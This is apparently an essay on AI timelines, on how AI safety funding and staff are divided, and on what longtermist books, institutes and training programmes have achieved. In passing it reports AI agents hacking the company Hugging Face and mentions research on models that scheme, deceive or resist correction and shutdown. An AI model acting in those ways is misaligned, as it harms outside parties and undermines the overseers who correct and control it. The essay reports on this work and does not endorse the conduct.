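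Ord's argument rests on a disagreement between experts, which one group's confidence doesn't settle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even people who fear extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years, not a few months. But a few years is still too soon for most books. Ord's assumption that the other expert is right half the time is also too generous to the slower forecasters. Todd's comparison found that they underestimated recent progress by more than the faster forecasters did.

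Ord's distinction between when AI could arrive and when it will is a better reply. The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for any deliberate slowdown. If governments ban superintelligence and it hasn't arrived by 2035, safety researchers will have had extra years to work, even if companies could have built it sooner without the ban.

Suppose a planner concludes from the new evidence that there is an 80% chance of transformative AI within five years. In expectation, a book that takes five years to write then keeps only a fifth of its value, so it has to be worth at least five times as much as the quick alternative. If she gives equal weight to this view and to Ord's 20%, her estimate returns to 50%, and the book has to be worth twice as much. Both multiples are higher if she also corrects for neglect.

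If an early deadline has an 80% chance, a community with 1,000 person-years of effort should put 800 into the early case, assuming nobody will do the late work later. If later workers could do at least 250 person-years of the late work, the whole community should work on the early case now. Working on the late case now would then take scarce, experienced people away from the work where they are most useful.

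In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback if AI takes longer. This is a good test for a whole community, but applied to each project separately, it would rule out every book and a great deal of urgent work.

Some slow work is still worth doing at 80%, such as groundwork for a treaty or a government career already well advanced, because nobody could do it quickly later. The bar for other slow work is much higher than it was in March. With a modest correction for neglect, a book three times as valuable as its author's best quick project was worth writing on Ord's forecast, but it isn't at 80%.

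## How money and people are divided now

People have criticized the current balance for opposite reasons. In 2022 Kulveit and Leech thought longtermists worked almost entirely on scales of years and decades. In 2026 Ord suspected that people working on AI risk had moved from hedging against very short timelines to betting on them. He wasn't sure, because it is hard to see all the work being done. He had noticed many more calls for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones, but what people call for doesn't always match what they fund.

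Both complaints could be fair, because Kulveit and Leech were asking how fast people act, while Ord was asking which deadline they are working toward. For example, a team that spends two years learning to catch AI models scheming is doing slow work for an early deadline. Published figures roughly show what kinds of work people do, but rarely which deadline the work is for.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its report *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and had already passed $150 million for 2026 when the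 report came out.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, gives estimates for the whole field. These are the seven largest funders by expected giving:

| Funder | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff on AI safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 |
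| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million | 2 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

Many of these numbers are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The digest adds up public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, so its 2025 figure is higher than Coefficient Giving's own. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, also counts AI's effects on young people as part of its AI programme, so not all of its $250 million will go to existential risk.

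#### Sorting the money by kind of work

The safest rule is to assign money to a kind of work only when the funder's own category names it. Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety research is the only large sum that meets this rule. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts that funding at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If all of it falls within the broader totals, research rose from 27% to 45% of the money. The other 55% went to a mix of work that includes security and field-building, for which Coefficient Giving hasn't published separate totals. Much of the research tests safety methods on existing AI models, so not all of it is basic research.

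The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, is even harder to sort. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $34.33 million in grants and lists "general support" as the purpose of nearly all of them. Recipients can choose to spend such grants on research, training or an emergency.

The fund's grants are easier to sort by risk. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an EA Forum post based on the websites of all 89 recipients, estimates that $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity and about $160,000 to other global catastrophic risks. The remaining $2.1 million went to other causes, including longevity and forecasting.

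The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, puts the total at just under $35 million, or about $43,000 per grant. The fund was important to people starting small projects, but its grants over nine years add up to about what Coefficient Giving committed every three days in August.

Even a complete list of grants wouldn't show how much goes to each kind of work, because funders categorize similar projects differently. Open Philanthropy put a $2.3 million grant for AI fellowships under "capacity building", a fair label for field-building, but put other AI grants, such as one for research at MIT, under "potential risks from advanced AI". The public list was also incomplete, and a reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that it might omit up to half of the 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. Manifund's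 *Trace* combines grants from about 20 sources, but it tags them by cause rather than by kind of work, and AI software assigns most of the tags.

Michael Dickens, who reviewed 77 organisations, estimates that work on getting governments and companies to adopt safety proposals receives less than 10% as much money as research. He calls this a quick estimate, but headcounts give it some support.

### People

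*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety, with a category and an estimated number of full-time staff for each. Adding up the active organisations gives 1,093 people:

| Category | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside AI models) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what AI models can do and how they behave) | 100 |
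| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| Miscellaneous technical research | 190 |
| Other technical work | 98 |
| Governance | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting, watchdogs and support for whistleblowers | 26 |

About a tenth as many people work in advocacy as in technical and non-technical research combined, which is close to the ratio Dickens gives for money. But many people in the governance category also put safety proposals into practice, including an estimated 50 at the European AI Office.

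The table has no category for field-building. It lists 20 staff at MATS, which trains people for careers in AI safety, under miscellaneous technical research. The table therefore doesn't show how many people recruit and train others, and it overstates how many do research.

The counts are rough. The list's compiler made what they called an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety staff, not the 30 listed. Another noticed that the compiler had raised the figures for past years at each revision, and suggested that the current total might be 50–100% too low. The list also predates most of the new funding.

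No comparable count exists for other existential risks, though some organisations working on them appear to have shrunk. A commenter on the historical funding data wrote that ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global disaster, had been forced to "massively downsize", and that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also become smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $30,000 for ALLFED in 2025.

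#### Is the field betting on an early deadline?

Half of the technical staff work on interpretability, evaluations or the safety of language models, all of which mainly concern existing AI systems. Only 2% work on theory. One would expect roughly this split if people were preparing for an early deadline.

The headcount could also look like this because experiments had become more productive. Coefficient Giving expanded its technical grants in early 2025 because more capable AI had made safety easier to study by experiment. As Greenblatt argued, much of this work would still be useful if transformative AI came late, so the headcount is only weak evidence for Ord's suspicion.

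Coefficient Giving's plans suggest that it isn't preparing only for transformative AI arriving by 2027. One team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, but Coefficient Giving says its other AI teams hedge across different dates. In March 2026 its chief executive wrote that some teams would concentrate on creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028. He said he would choose this longer-term growth over a large increase in AI grants in 2026 if he couldn't have both.

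### Emergency capacity

Kulveit and Leech's complaint has held up better. The headcount has no category for rapid response, and the best-documented team dedicated to it, Sentinel, is tiny. By November 2025, Sur and Sempere had secured $700,000 of Sentinel's projected $1.6 million budget. That is about 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI that year. Most of Sentinel's work is watching for emergencies rather than responding to them.

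Field-building gets far more money. Kairos, an organisation that trains people and helps start new AI safety groups, received $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. That averages $25 million a year, about 16 times Sentinel's full budget.

These ratios don't prove that emergency work deserves more money. A few forecasters and a list of volunteers cost little, and a team of 40 reservists couldn't use $50 million. Sentinel's $900,000 shortfall is better evidence of neglect, because its founders already had specific plans for the money. A donor would still have to judge whether those plans would work.

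The figures for dedicated rapid-response work also leave out people who would drop other work in an emergency. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped conduct an independent investigation. Because Redwood is a research organisation, a breakdown of grants or staff would count him under research. Nobody has published an estimate of how many others could or would switch at short notice.

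### How funders' procedures shape the division

A project that needs money before it can start has to add the funder's decision time to its own reaction time. Decision times vary enormously:

| Funder | Time to a decision | Expected AI safety grants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main round | About five months after the application deadline | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | Two months after the deadline | $20 million |
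| Coefficient Giving | 12 days from the first conversation, in one case | $1 billion |
| Manifund | Sometimes days | $6 million |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund took applications for its 2026 main round until 22 April and planned to announce its recommendations in September. Anyone responding to an event in May would have missed the deadline. However, the fund can pay "speculation grants" before a round is finished. In 2025, it had already paid out $6.15 million (18%) of the recommended money this way.

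Lightcone Commons is a new platform where donors choose whose recommendations to follow. It uses the same method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund but plans a round every three months. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) expects $15–25 million from the platform's first round, including some of the Long-Term Future Fund's last money.

Three funders specialise in making grants quickly. Manifund lets each grantmaker approve projects independently, BlueDot Impact makes quick grants to new projects and individuals, and AISTOF pools donors' money to fill urgent gaps. Together they give perhaps $20 million a year, or about 1% of the $1.8 billion that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* forecasts from all funders in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* advertised a fund, open to any donor, that could act within days, but Longview is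 now closing it, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

Grants that are decided quickly don't always fund rapid-response work, however. Coefficient Giving decided in 12 days to give $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The institute will probably take years to produce results. Coefficient Giving has become much faster at making decisions since 2022, but it still funds mainly the slower kinds of work.

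Decision speed also affects who applies. A funder that takes five months to decide will tend to get applicants who can wait, such as established organisations. EA Funds points out that people who can't get money in time may take a PhD place or a secure job instead. Its new Transformative AI Fund, which replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, therefore plans to accept applications at any time and answer them quickly, with most grants below $150,000.

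#### Staff time and grant size

If Coefficient Giving's grants averaged $43,000, as the Long-Term Future Fund's do, it would have to make about 23,000 of them to spend $1 billion in a year, or more than 300 for each of its 70 AI safety staff. It therefore has to make large grants, which gives a big advantage to organisations that can absorb them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, says a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

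One reader, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled by this shortage of staff. He could immediately name five good organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The reply was that Coefficient Giving might think the extra money would do too little good, or might not have time to reassess an organisation so soon after its last grant. The lack of time would be a serious problem in an emergency, when an organisation's needs could change within a week.

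According to the same post, shorter timelines led the AI teams to put more effort into finding founders for new organisations, and they closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. Ord lists founding an organisation among the projects that take years to produce results, so here shorter timelines have led to more of the work he thinks they discourage. Some of these organisations may start helping within months, but the others will be of little use if timelines do turn out to be short.

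#### Grant length

Several of Coefficient Giving's recent grants cover more than one year. Redwood is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting and research group Epoch AI $68 million over three. An organisation with three years of funding can hire people who want job security and start projects that take years to produce results. If it had only one year of funding, its managers would have good reason to choose work they could show a funder within months.

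An organisation with a long grant can still respond quickly to a crisis. If the grant is for general support, managers can move staff to an emergency without asking permission, though they may need it if the grant pays for a specific project.

#### Legal limits and preferences

The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers left partly because of legal constraints. Many of the grants that most excited them went to individuals or companies, or came close to political advocacy, which created extra work and risk for the charity that housed the fund. The manager who announced the closure admitted that, over time, this had affected which grants he was willing to consider. An emergency team would often want to fund such individuals and companies. Lightcone Commons can do so, which removes an obstacle like the one that stopped Epidemic Forecasting from hiring forecasters in 2020.

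Funders' growing preference for AI also makes it harder to prepare for several dangers at once. The Long-Term Future Fund could support any longtermist project, but in recent years it mostly supported AI work. Its replacement will fund work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. Sentinel watches for new viruses and military conflicts as well as AI incidents, so part of its work falls outside what the new fund will support.

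## What foundational writing, research and field-building have achieved

Most longtermist money still funds slow work, so it matters what that work has achieved. Judging a book, a research programme or a training course requires knowing what changed, how long it took, and what would have happened anyway. The last is by far the hardest to find out.

Successful projects probably bring things forward more often than they cause things that would never have happened. Suppose a book persuades officials to take a risk seriously in 2015 instead of 2018. If they have until 2040 to prepare, later workers may well have made up for the three-year delay without the book. But if they have only until 2019, the book gives them four years to prepare instead of one.

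### Two books

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), began a book on existential risk in 2009. Its chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history of FHI by one of its researchers, gives the main dates:

| Year | Event | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
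| 2009 | Bostrom starts the original book | 0 |
| 2011 | FHI circulates an early manuscript at a conference and hires its first technical AI safety researcher | 2 |
| 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out and becomes a bestseller | 5 |
| 2015 | FHI researchers win $1.8 million in AI safety grants, and Bostrom speaks at the UN | 6 |
| 2017–18 | FHI starts a programme on AI governance and receives £14.9 million from Open Philanthropy | 8–9 |

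Bostrom's book took five years to write and publish, which is all the time Ord allows for a book to have its effect. Its largest visible effects came later, but some came before Bostrom had finished it. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote research papers on the problems the drafts raised. Demis Hassabis, from the newly founded DeepMind, spoke at the 2011 conference where the manuscript circulated.

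Sandberg credits the book with helping to start a worldwide conversation about AI. A similar conversation would have started anyway, because AI improved in the 2010s faster than even specialists expected. But without the book, people who became worried around 2015 would have had to piece the arguments together from scattered papers. FHI would probably also have had less money, since its funding rose substantially after the book's success. No one knows how many years the book saved, and Sandberg warns that his history isn't impartial.

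Ord wasn't sure he should start *The Precipice*, because he thought transformative AI might come too soon. The book came out in March 2020, and officials noticed it quickly. Ord contributed to the UN's Human Development Report that year and advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk. The British prime minister later quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly.

COVID-19 makes it hard to say how much of this to credit to the book. As Sandberg points out, the pandemic had made officials far more interested in global risks, and they would have asked somebody for advice. Ord happened to have just published a readable book on the subject. He deserves credit for being ready, but nobody could have planned that timing.

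Speeches and reports are also only signs of attention, since a prime minister can quote a philosopher without funding any preparation for pandemics. The readers who told Ord that the book had inspired them to work on the largest risks may matter more, because each could contribute for decades. But the results of their work will take longer to appear, and nobody has counted how many such readers there are.

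The idea of existential risk took much longer to reach officials than *The Precipice* did. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risks in 2002, and he and other researchers at FHI refined the concept for years. *The Precipice*, which Sandberg calls the first book-length treatment for a wide audience, came out about 18 years after that paper, and a prime minister later quoted it. A new idea today will probably take longer to reach officials than a popular book about an old one.

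### What drew people into the work

Another way to judge books is to ask people why they do what they do. In late 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who mostly worked on longtermist causes or were interested in doing so. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, explains that it mainly invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to have unusually valuable careers. Respondents said what had most increased the good they expected to do, and Open Philanthropy divided up the credit:

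| | Organisations | Specific people | Books, posts and other content | Groups and discussion platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out personal contacts | 60–70% | not counted | 20–30% | 10–20% |
| Including personal contacts | about 40% | about 30% | about 15% | about 10% |

On the second measure, conversations and other direct contact got about twice as much credit as writing. That measure relies on only one question about each person's few largest influences. It probably also understates the influence of writing, because someone who credits a conversation with a colleague may not know that the colleague entered the field because of a book.

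The works of Bostrom, the philosopher Peter Singer and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, were among the most influential items on the list. So were FHI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and local and university groups.

Before the survey, Open Philanthropy had thought that a handful of efforts might be more than 100 times as influential as the others. The differences in the survey results were large, but much smaller than that. This is a reason to be careful with the argument that one exceptional slow project can make up for many failures. However, the survey covered only 34 well-known items, so it couldn't show how much better they were than projects nobody remembers.

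Most of the influences respondents reported date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey provides fairly good evidence about *Superintelligence* but almost none about *The Precipice*, which had been out for only about six months.

Respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at 20, on average, but thought 16 would have been the best age for them. University groups received 65–75% of the credit given to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. These figures would support outreach to schools if there were plenty of time, but a British 16-year-old who hears about AI safety in 2026 will finish a first degree in about 2031, and many current forecasts put transformative AI before then.

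#### The people who never joined

Rose stresses that the survey mostly collected success stories. It couldn't reach people whom a book or meeting had put off entirely, or many who started down this path and later left it. This matters most for influences that divide people. Respondents complained more often about organisations and writing associated with the rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking and AI risk, than about other influences. Some of these still had a large positive effect overall, but the survey shows this only for people who had stayed.

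Which organisation ranks highest can also depend on who is surveyed. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% named 80,000 Hours as the most influential effective altruist resource for their careers, and 7% named the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy had put both organisations in its top group. The 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy results probably differ more because of who answered than because of what either organisation did.

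Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* was open to anyone in effective altruism and had about ten times as many respondents. It asked what had happened over the previous year to make them more or less likely to stay involved. Personal contacts were the only influence, good or bad, that affected a majority. The most engaged respondents were more likely than others to say these contacts had helped, and also more likely to say they had done harm.

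Both surveys suggest that people matter more than any particular programme. An organisation can print more copies of a book within weeks, but finding or training experienced people who are good at talking to newcomers takes longer. A field that grows too quickly may therefore lose the personal contact that most helped its earlier members.

### One line of research that reached practice and one that mostly didn't

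In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published a way to train AI on human judgements. A person picks the better of two attempts at a task, and a second AI model learns from many such comparisons to predict which attempts people will prefer. The AI being trained then practises until its attempts score highly with the second model. The researchers used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to define with a formula.

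OpenAI used the same approach to make its language models follow instructions, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. The work took about five years to go from a simulated robot to a product with millions of users. Tomek Korbak's doctoral research also found practical use. Korbak studied how to align language models with reinforcement learning when GPT-2 was state of the art, and later applied those techniques at Anthropic, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

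This research changed what AI companies do, but it may not have reduced existential risk. It gave developers a practical way to make models more helpful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests. It also made chatbots good enough to sell, which brought money and talent to the companies whose race worries safety researchers. Christiano responded to this criticism in 2023 by arguing that the research had sped up AI only slightly, and that work on harder alignment problems needed a basic method to build on.

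If companies would soon have found a similar method by themselves, both the harm and the benefit of safety researchers' work on it were small. Safety researchers can't take full credit for the method while saying that its commercial effects would have happened without them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, took a very different approach. In its 2014 agenda, MIRI set out to work out the mathematics of a reliable reasoning system before anyone built one. One problem was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove. Another was how to build an AI that wouldn't resist being corrected or switched off.

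MIRI made progress on the first problem. In 2016 its researchers published "Logical Induction", which describes a way to assign probabilities to unproved statements so that the probabilities become more accurate over time. But AI companies train large neural networks rather than building systems from such theories. Nobody fully understands how these networks reason, and it isn't clear how to apply the mathematics to them.

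The second problem had more influence, mostly as an idea. In 2015, Yudkowsky, two MIRI colleagues and Stuart Armstrong of FHI published a paper on "corrigibility", the property of accepting correction. Safety researchers still use the term, though the paper didn't solve the problem. MIRI moved on to other research, which it said in 2020 had largely failed. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

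The two agendas differ in how likely anyone was to use the results, and in how likely someone else was to produce them. A rough way to combine these is:

credit = value if used × chance of use × chance that nobody else would have done it in time

Suppose that learning from feedback was worth 100 units if used, had a 90% chance of being used, and had a 10% chance of not being developed without safety researchers. The expected value of their work on it was then 9 units. Suppose also that a mathematical theory of safe AI was worth 1,000 units if used, and that without MIRI there was a 90% chance nobody would have developed one in time. MIRI's agenda was then the better choice if the theory had more than a 1% chance of being used.

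In 2014 nobody could have told a 0.5% chance from a 5% one, so the agenda's failure to reach practice doesn't show that starting it was a mistake. It's a better argument against starting a similar agenda now, when there is less time and AI companies have settled on a very different kind of system. MIRI also helped in ways that weren't part of its agenda, since Yudkowsky's writing was among the strongest influences reported in Open Philanthropy's survey.

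### What a research institute produced

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, but it lasted until 2024. Its members worked on many subjects and often called this work macrostrategy, the study of how present choices could affect humanity's long-run future. In about its first 20 months, FHI published 40 journal papers with only three paid researchers besides Bostrom.

Much of that early work was about the ethics of improving human abilities, for example with drugs that help people think. FHI did some of it mainly to satisfy grant conditions. By about 2010 FHI considered the subject much less important than AI and global catastrophes, and had moved most of its effort to those. A donor who judged FHI by its first three years would have been judging largely work that it was about to abandon.

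FHI's later work was more useful to other longtermists. Its researchers pioneered systematic surveys of when AI experts expect human-level AI, and such surveys are now common. Ord based his 2014 argument for building capacity on one of them. He and two other researchers used the fossil record to show that natural disasters are unlikely to cause human extinction soon, which made human-made dangers seem much more important. FHI researchers also modelled how a race that only one developer can win pushes all of them to take too little care.

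FHI also helped people start projects and organisations elsewhere. Its AI governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. One of its administrators became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A group blog that FHI helped launch in 2006 led to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI safety has taken place.

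Sandberg says that people outside FHI did most of the field-building on many of its subjects, and that FHI often contributed a stable place for them to meet and talk. That role is modest, but university departments rarely offer it to people whose subject isn't yet an established field.

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team that Open Philanthropy set up around 2019 to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes. The team wrote long reports on when transformative AI might arrive, how fast it might then improve, how much it could change the economy, and whether it might seek power. Open Philanthropy employed these researchers and could change its grants as soon as they persuaded it, whereas FHI's ideas often had to pass through books and students before anyone acted on them.

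The drawback is that a funder may hear only what it already believes. Joe Carlsmith, who later became the team's leader, says the team tried to write so that a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy could follow the argument and point out mistakes. Most of Open Philanthropy's audience would not read hundreds of pages, but a few critics could check parts of them.

#### Dependence on a university or a donor

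FHI gained prestige from being part of Oxford but eventually closed because of the university's rules. Sandberg reports that one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. FHI's lead researchers and younger staff gradually left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024.

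Sandberg blames FHI as well as the faculty. He thinks FHI's members put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how others at Oxford would take what they said. The institute had also kept the informal habits of a tiny group after growing to about 40 people.

According to *Future of Humanity Institute*, a reference page for effective altruists, Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $20 million by July 2022, about 80 times as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund had. Much of Open Philanthropy's largest grant went unspent because FHI's host faculty had too little capacity to process new hires and then stopped hiring. Funders who want slow work to last therefore have to consider who will employ the researchers as well as who will pay them.

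Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund started making grants in February 2022 and within months had promised more than $100 million. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned the same week, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Some organisations had already hired people in expectation of grants they would never receive, and others worried that they might have to return what they had spent.

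Field-builders had good reasons to grow when so much money was available. After projects lost their FTX money, other funders soon offered help, and Open Philanthropy invited the longtermist projects among them to apply for funding. That saved some good work but made the field even more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The field still has this weakness, since Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to provide more than half of this year's AI safety grants.

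A donor can reduce the damage without giving less. If a training programme receives three years of money in advance, its managers will have time to look for other support if the donor fails, whereas with monthly payments against a three-year promise, they may have to dismiss staff within weeks. Sandberg draws a similar lesson from FHI's history, concluding that lasting grants with few conditions are more valuable for long-term research than big ones.

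### How fields grow

Philanthropists had tried to create new fields long before AI governance existed, with mixed results. Muehlhauser (2017) reviewed several of these attempts for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked.

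Bioethics is the case he studied most closely. Until the 1960s, American doctors decided for themselves what was ethical in medicine. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full-time. Philanthropists helped pay for the Hastings Center, which opened in 1969, and the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars within three years.

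In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 15 years after the Hastings Center was founded, 84% required one. Hospitals changed much faster once a presidential commission encouraged them to set up ethics committees. About 4% of hospitals in a 1983 survey had a committee, and two years later the figure was 60%.

Europe gives a rough idea of what would have happened without this opportunity. It had the same new treatments, but British and Dutch medical societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained far less influential. American doctors had left that work undone, so funding new centres was probably not the only reason bioethicists gained influence in the United States. Muehlhauser thinks the funders did most of the right things and then "got lucky" with how much difference they made.

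AI governance offered a similar opportunity. When Allan Dafoe started FHI's programme in 2017, few others were studying how governments should handle very advanced AI. By the time governments became interested a few years later, his colleagues had already done some of the thinking. Without them, officials would have found other advisers, perhaps from the AI companies, but those advisers would have had less time to prepare. The field has since grown to more than 200 people.

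Nanotechnology shows how early publicity can hurt a field. Advocates of building machines atom by atom sought public attention before doing much technical work, and they disparaged chemists. Muehlhauser thinks the resulting hostility may have stunted the field's growth. The same thing may have happened to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later.

FHI handled AI researchers more carefully. Many of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, so FHI members began publishing at their conferences. This took longer than writing newspaper articles, but the field gained researchers who could explain its concerns in terms their colleagues respected. A group that expects transformative AI within two years may be tempted to skip this step and go straight to the public. If AI comes later than that, skipping it could hurt the field, as happened with nanotechnology.

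Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI safety and partly because good histories of them existed. People write fewer histories of fields that failed, so his sample probably makes field-building look easier than it is. Some of his successes also had advantages that AI safety lacks. The economists and activists behind neoliberalism spent decades developing and spreading their ideas, but their proposals happened to benefit corporations and their wealthy owners, who could pay for the work.

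### Training programmes

The training programme MATS produces results sooner than a new academic field can. It first ran in the winter of 2021–22, and by 2023 one of its alumni had co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When MATS asked alumni about the programme's other effects, one replied that Apollo "would counterfactually not exist" without it. If so, MATS helped create an important organisation in less than two years.

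*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a broader survey of the first four groups of trainees. Seventy-two alumni (46%) replied, and 78% of respondents worked on AI alignment or control. About a quarter said the programme had brought forward a publication by at least a month, and 10% said by more than six months.

People with disappointing careers are less likely to answer such surveys. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply did so, to 90%, if they all did. MATS surveyed its alumni again in late 2025 and received 123 replies, but *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that these too came mostly from engaged and successful people.

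Even a perfect survey response rate wouldn't show what MATS caused, because MATS picks people who already want to work on AI safety and are good at research, and many of them would have found another way into the field. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of several such programmes, points out that MATS's published survey had no comparison group. The survey also combined people who would "possibly" have had the same outcome without MATS with those who "probably" would. Chris Clay, who has collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships, publicly asked in January 2024 for someone to study how many would have entered the field anyway. The audit found no sign that anyone had done so.

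Such a study wouldn't be very difficult. MATS could compare applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one. If 70% of the first group and 80% of the second were working on AI safety two years later, the programme would have brought in about one extra person for every ten it trained. Judging by the publication figures, the other nine might still have learned faster. MATS began reviewing all its applications centrally in summer 2026, which should make the comparison easier.

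Giving What We Can has done more to estimate what would have happened anyway. It asked members how much they would have given without it, and counted only what they gave beyond that. For 2020 to 2022, it estimated that each dollar it spent generated about $30 for effective charities, or $9 on cautious assumptions. Both estimates come from the organisation, and people aren't very good at reporting what they would otherwise have done. The estimates are still far more useful than a count of its 10,000 members, many of whom would have given something without a pledge.

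### Recruits who strengthened AI companies

Critics of AI safety field-building say it supplied talent to the companies creating the danger. Amodei is the most important example. He helped write an FHI-led report on malicious uses of AI in 2018 and now runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 to develop AI more safely. The company is now among the fastest developers of advanced AI.

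Only about 1% of respondents to the first MATS alumni survey said they worked on making AI more capable. That figure doesn't settle the argument, because someone who works on alignment at Anthropic counts as working on alignment, while a critic may think that person is helping a dangerous company release its next model.

One defence of training programmes is that the safety field is small, so adding researchers enlarges it substantially. Suppose 10,000 researchers are making AI more capable and 1,000 are making it safer, and a programme adds 500 to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. If progress is proportional to the number of capability researchers, the extra 500 bring a deadline ten years away about six months closer. But the safety field, now 50% larger, still completes about 43% more work by then.

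With these numbers, a programme increases total safety work if more than about 9% of its recruits do any. That threshold is easy to meet with average recruits. But the calculation gives everyone equal weight, and one founder of a leading AI company may speed up AI progress more than hundreds of ordinary researchers. Field-builders should probably worry more about the few people who might start an AI company than about trainees who take jobs at one.

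#### Whether to leave

In an open letter on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio told employees of leading AI companies to leave if they truly put safety first. Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, has worked on reducing its risks since ChatGPT came out. He argued that the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to release.

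He also invited them to join LawZero, his non-profit for building safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, but he wrote that it lacked time and people. Recruiting for his own organisation gave him an interest in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

Some had already left, including Joe Benton, who announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that he was moving to METR, which is independent of the companies. Benton thinks competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If that's right, a safety researcher inside a company can improve its safety methods without changing how much it is willing to spend on using them.

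Bengio accepted that there are "real reasons" for employees to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than outsiders. Anthropic also defends its work by arguing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors" catch up. Parmy Olson, who quotes this argument in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, finds it hard to disprove, which she means as a criticism.

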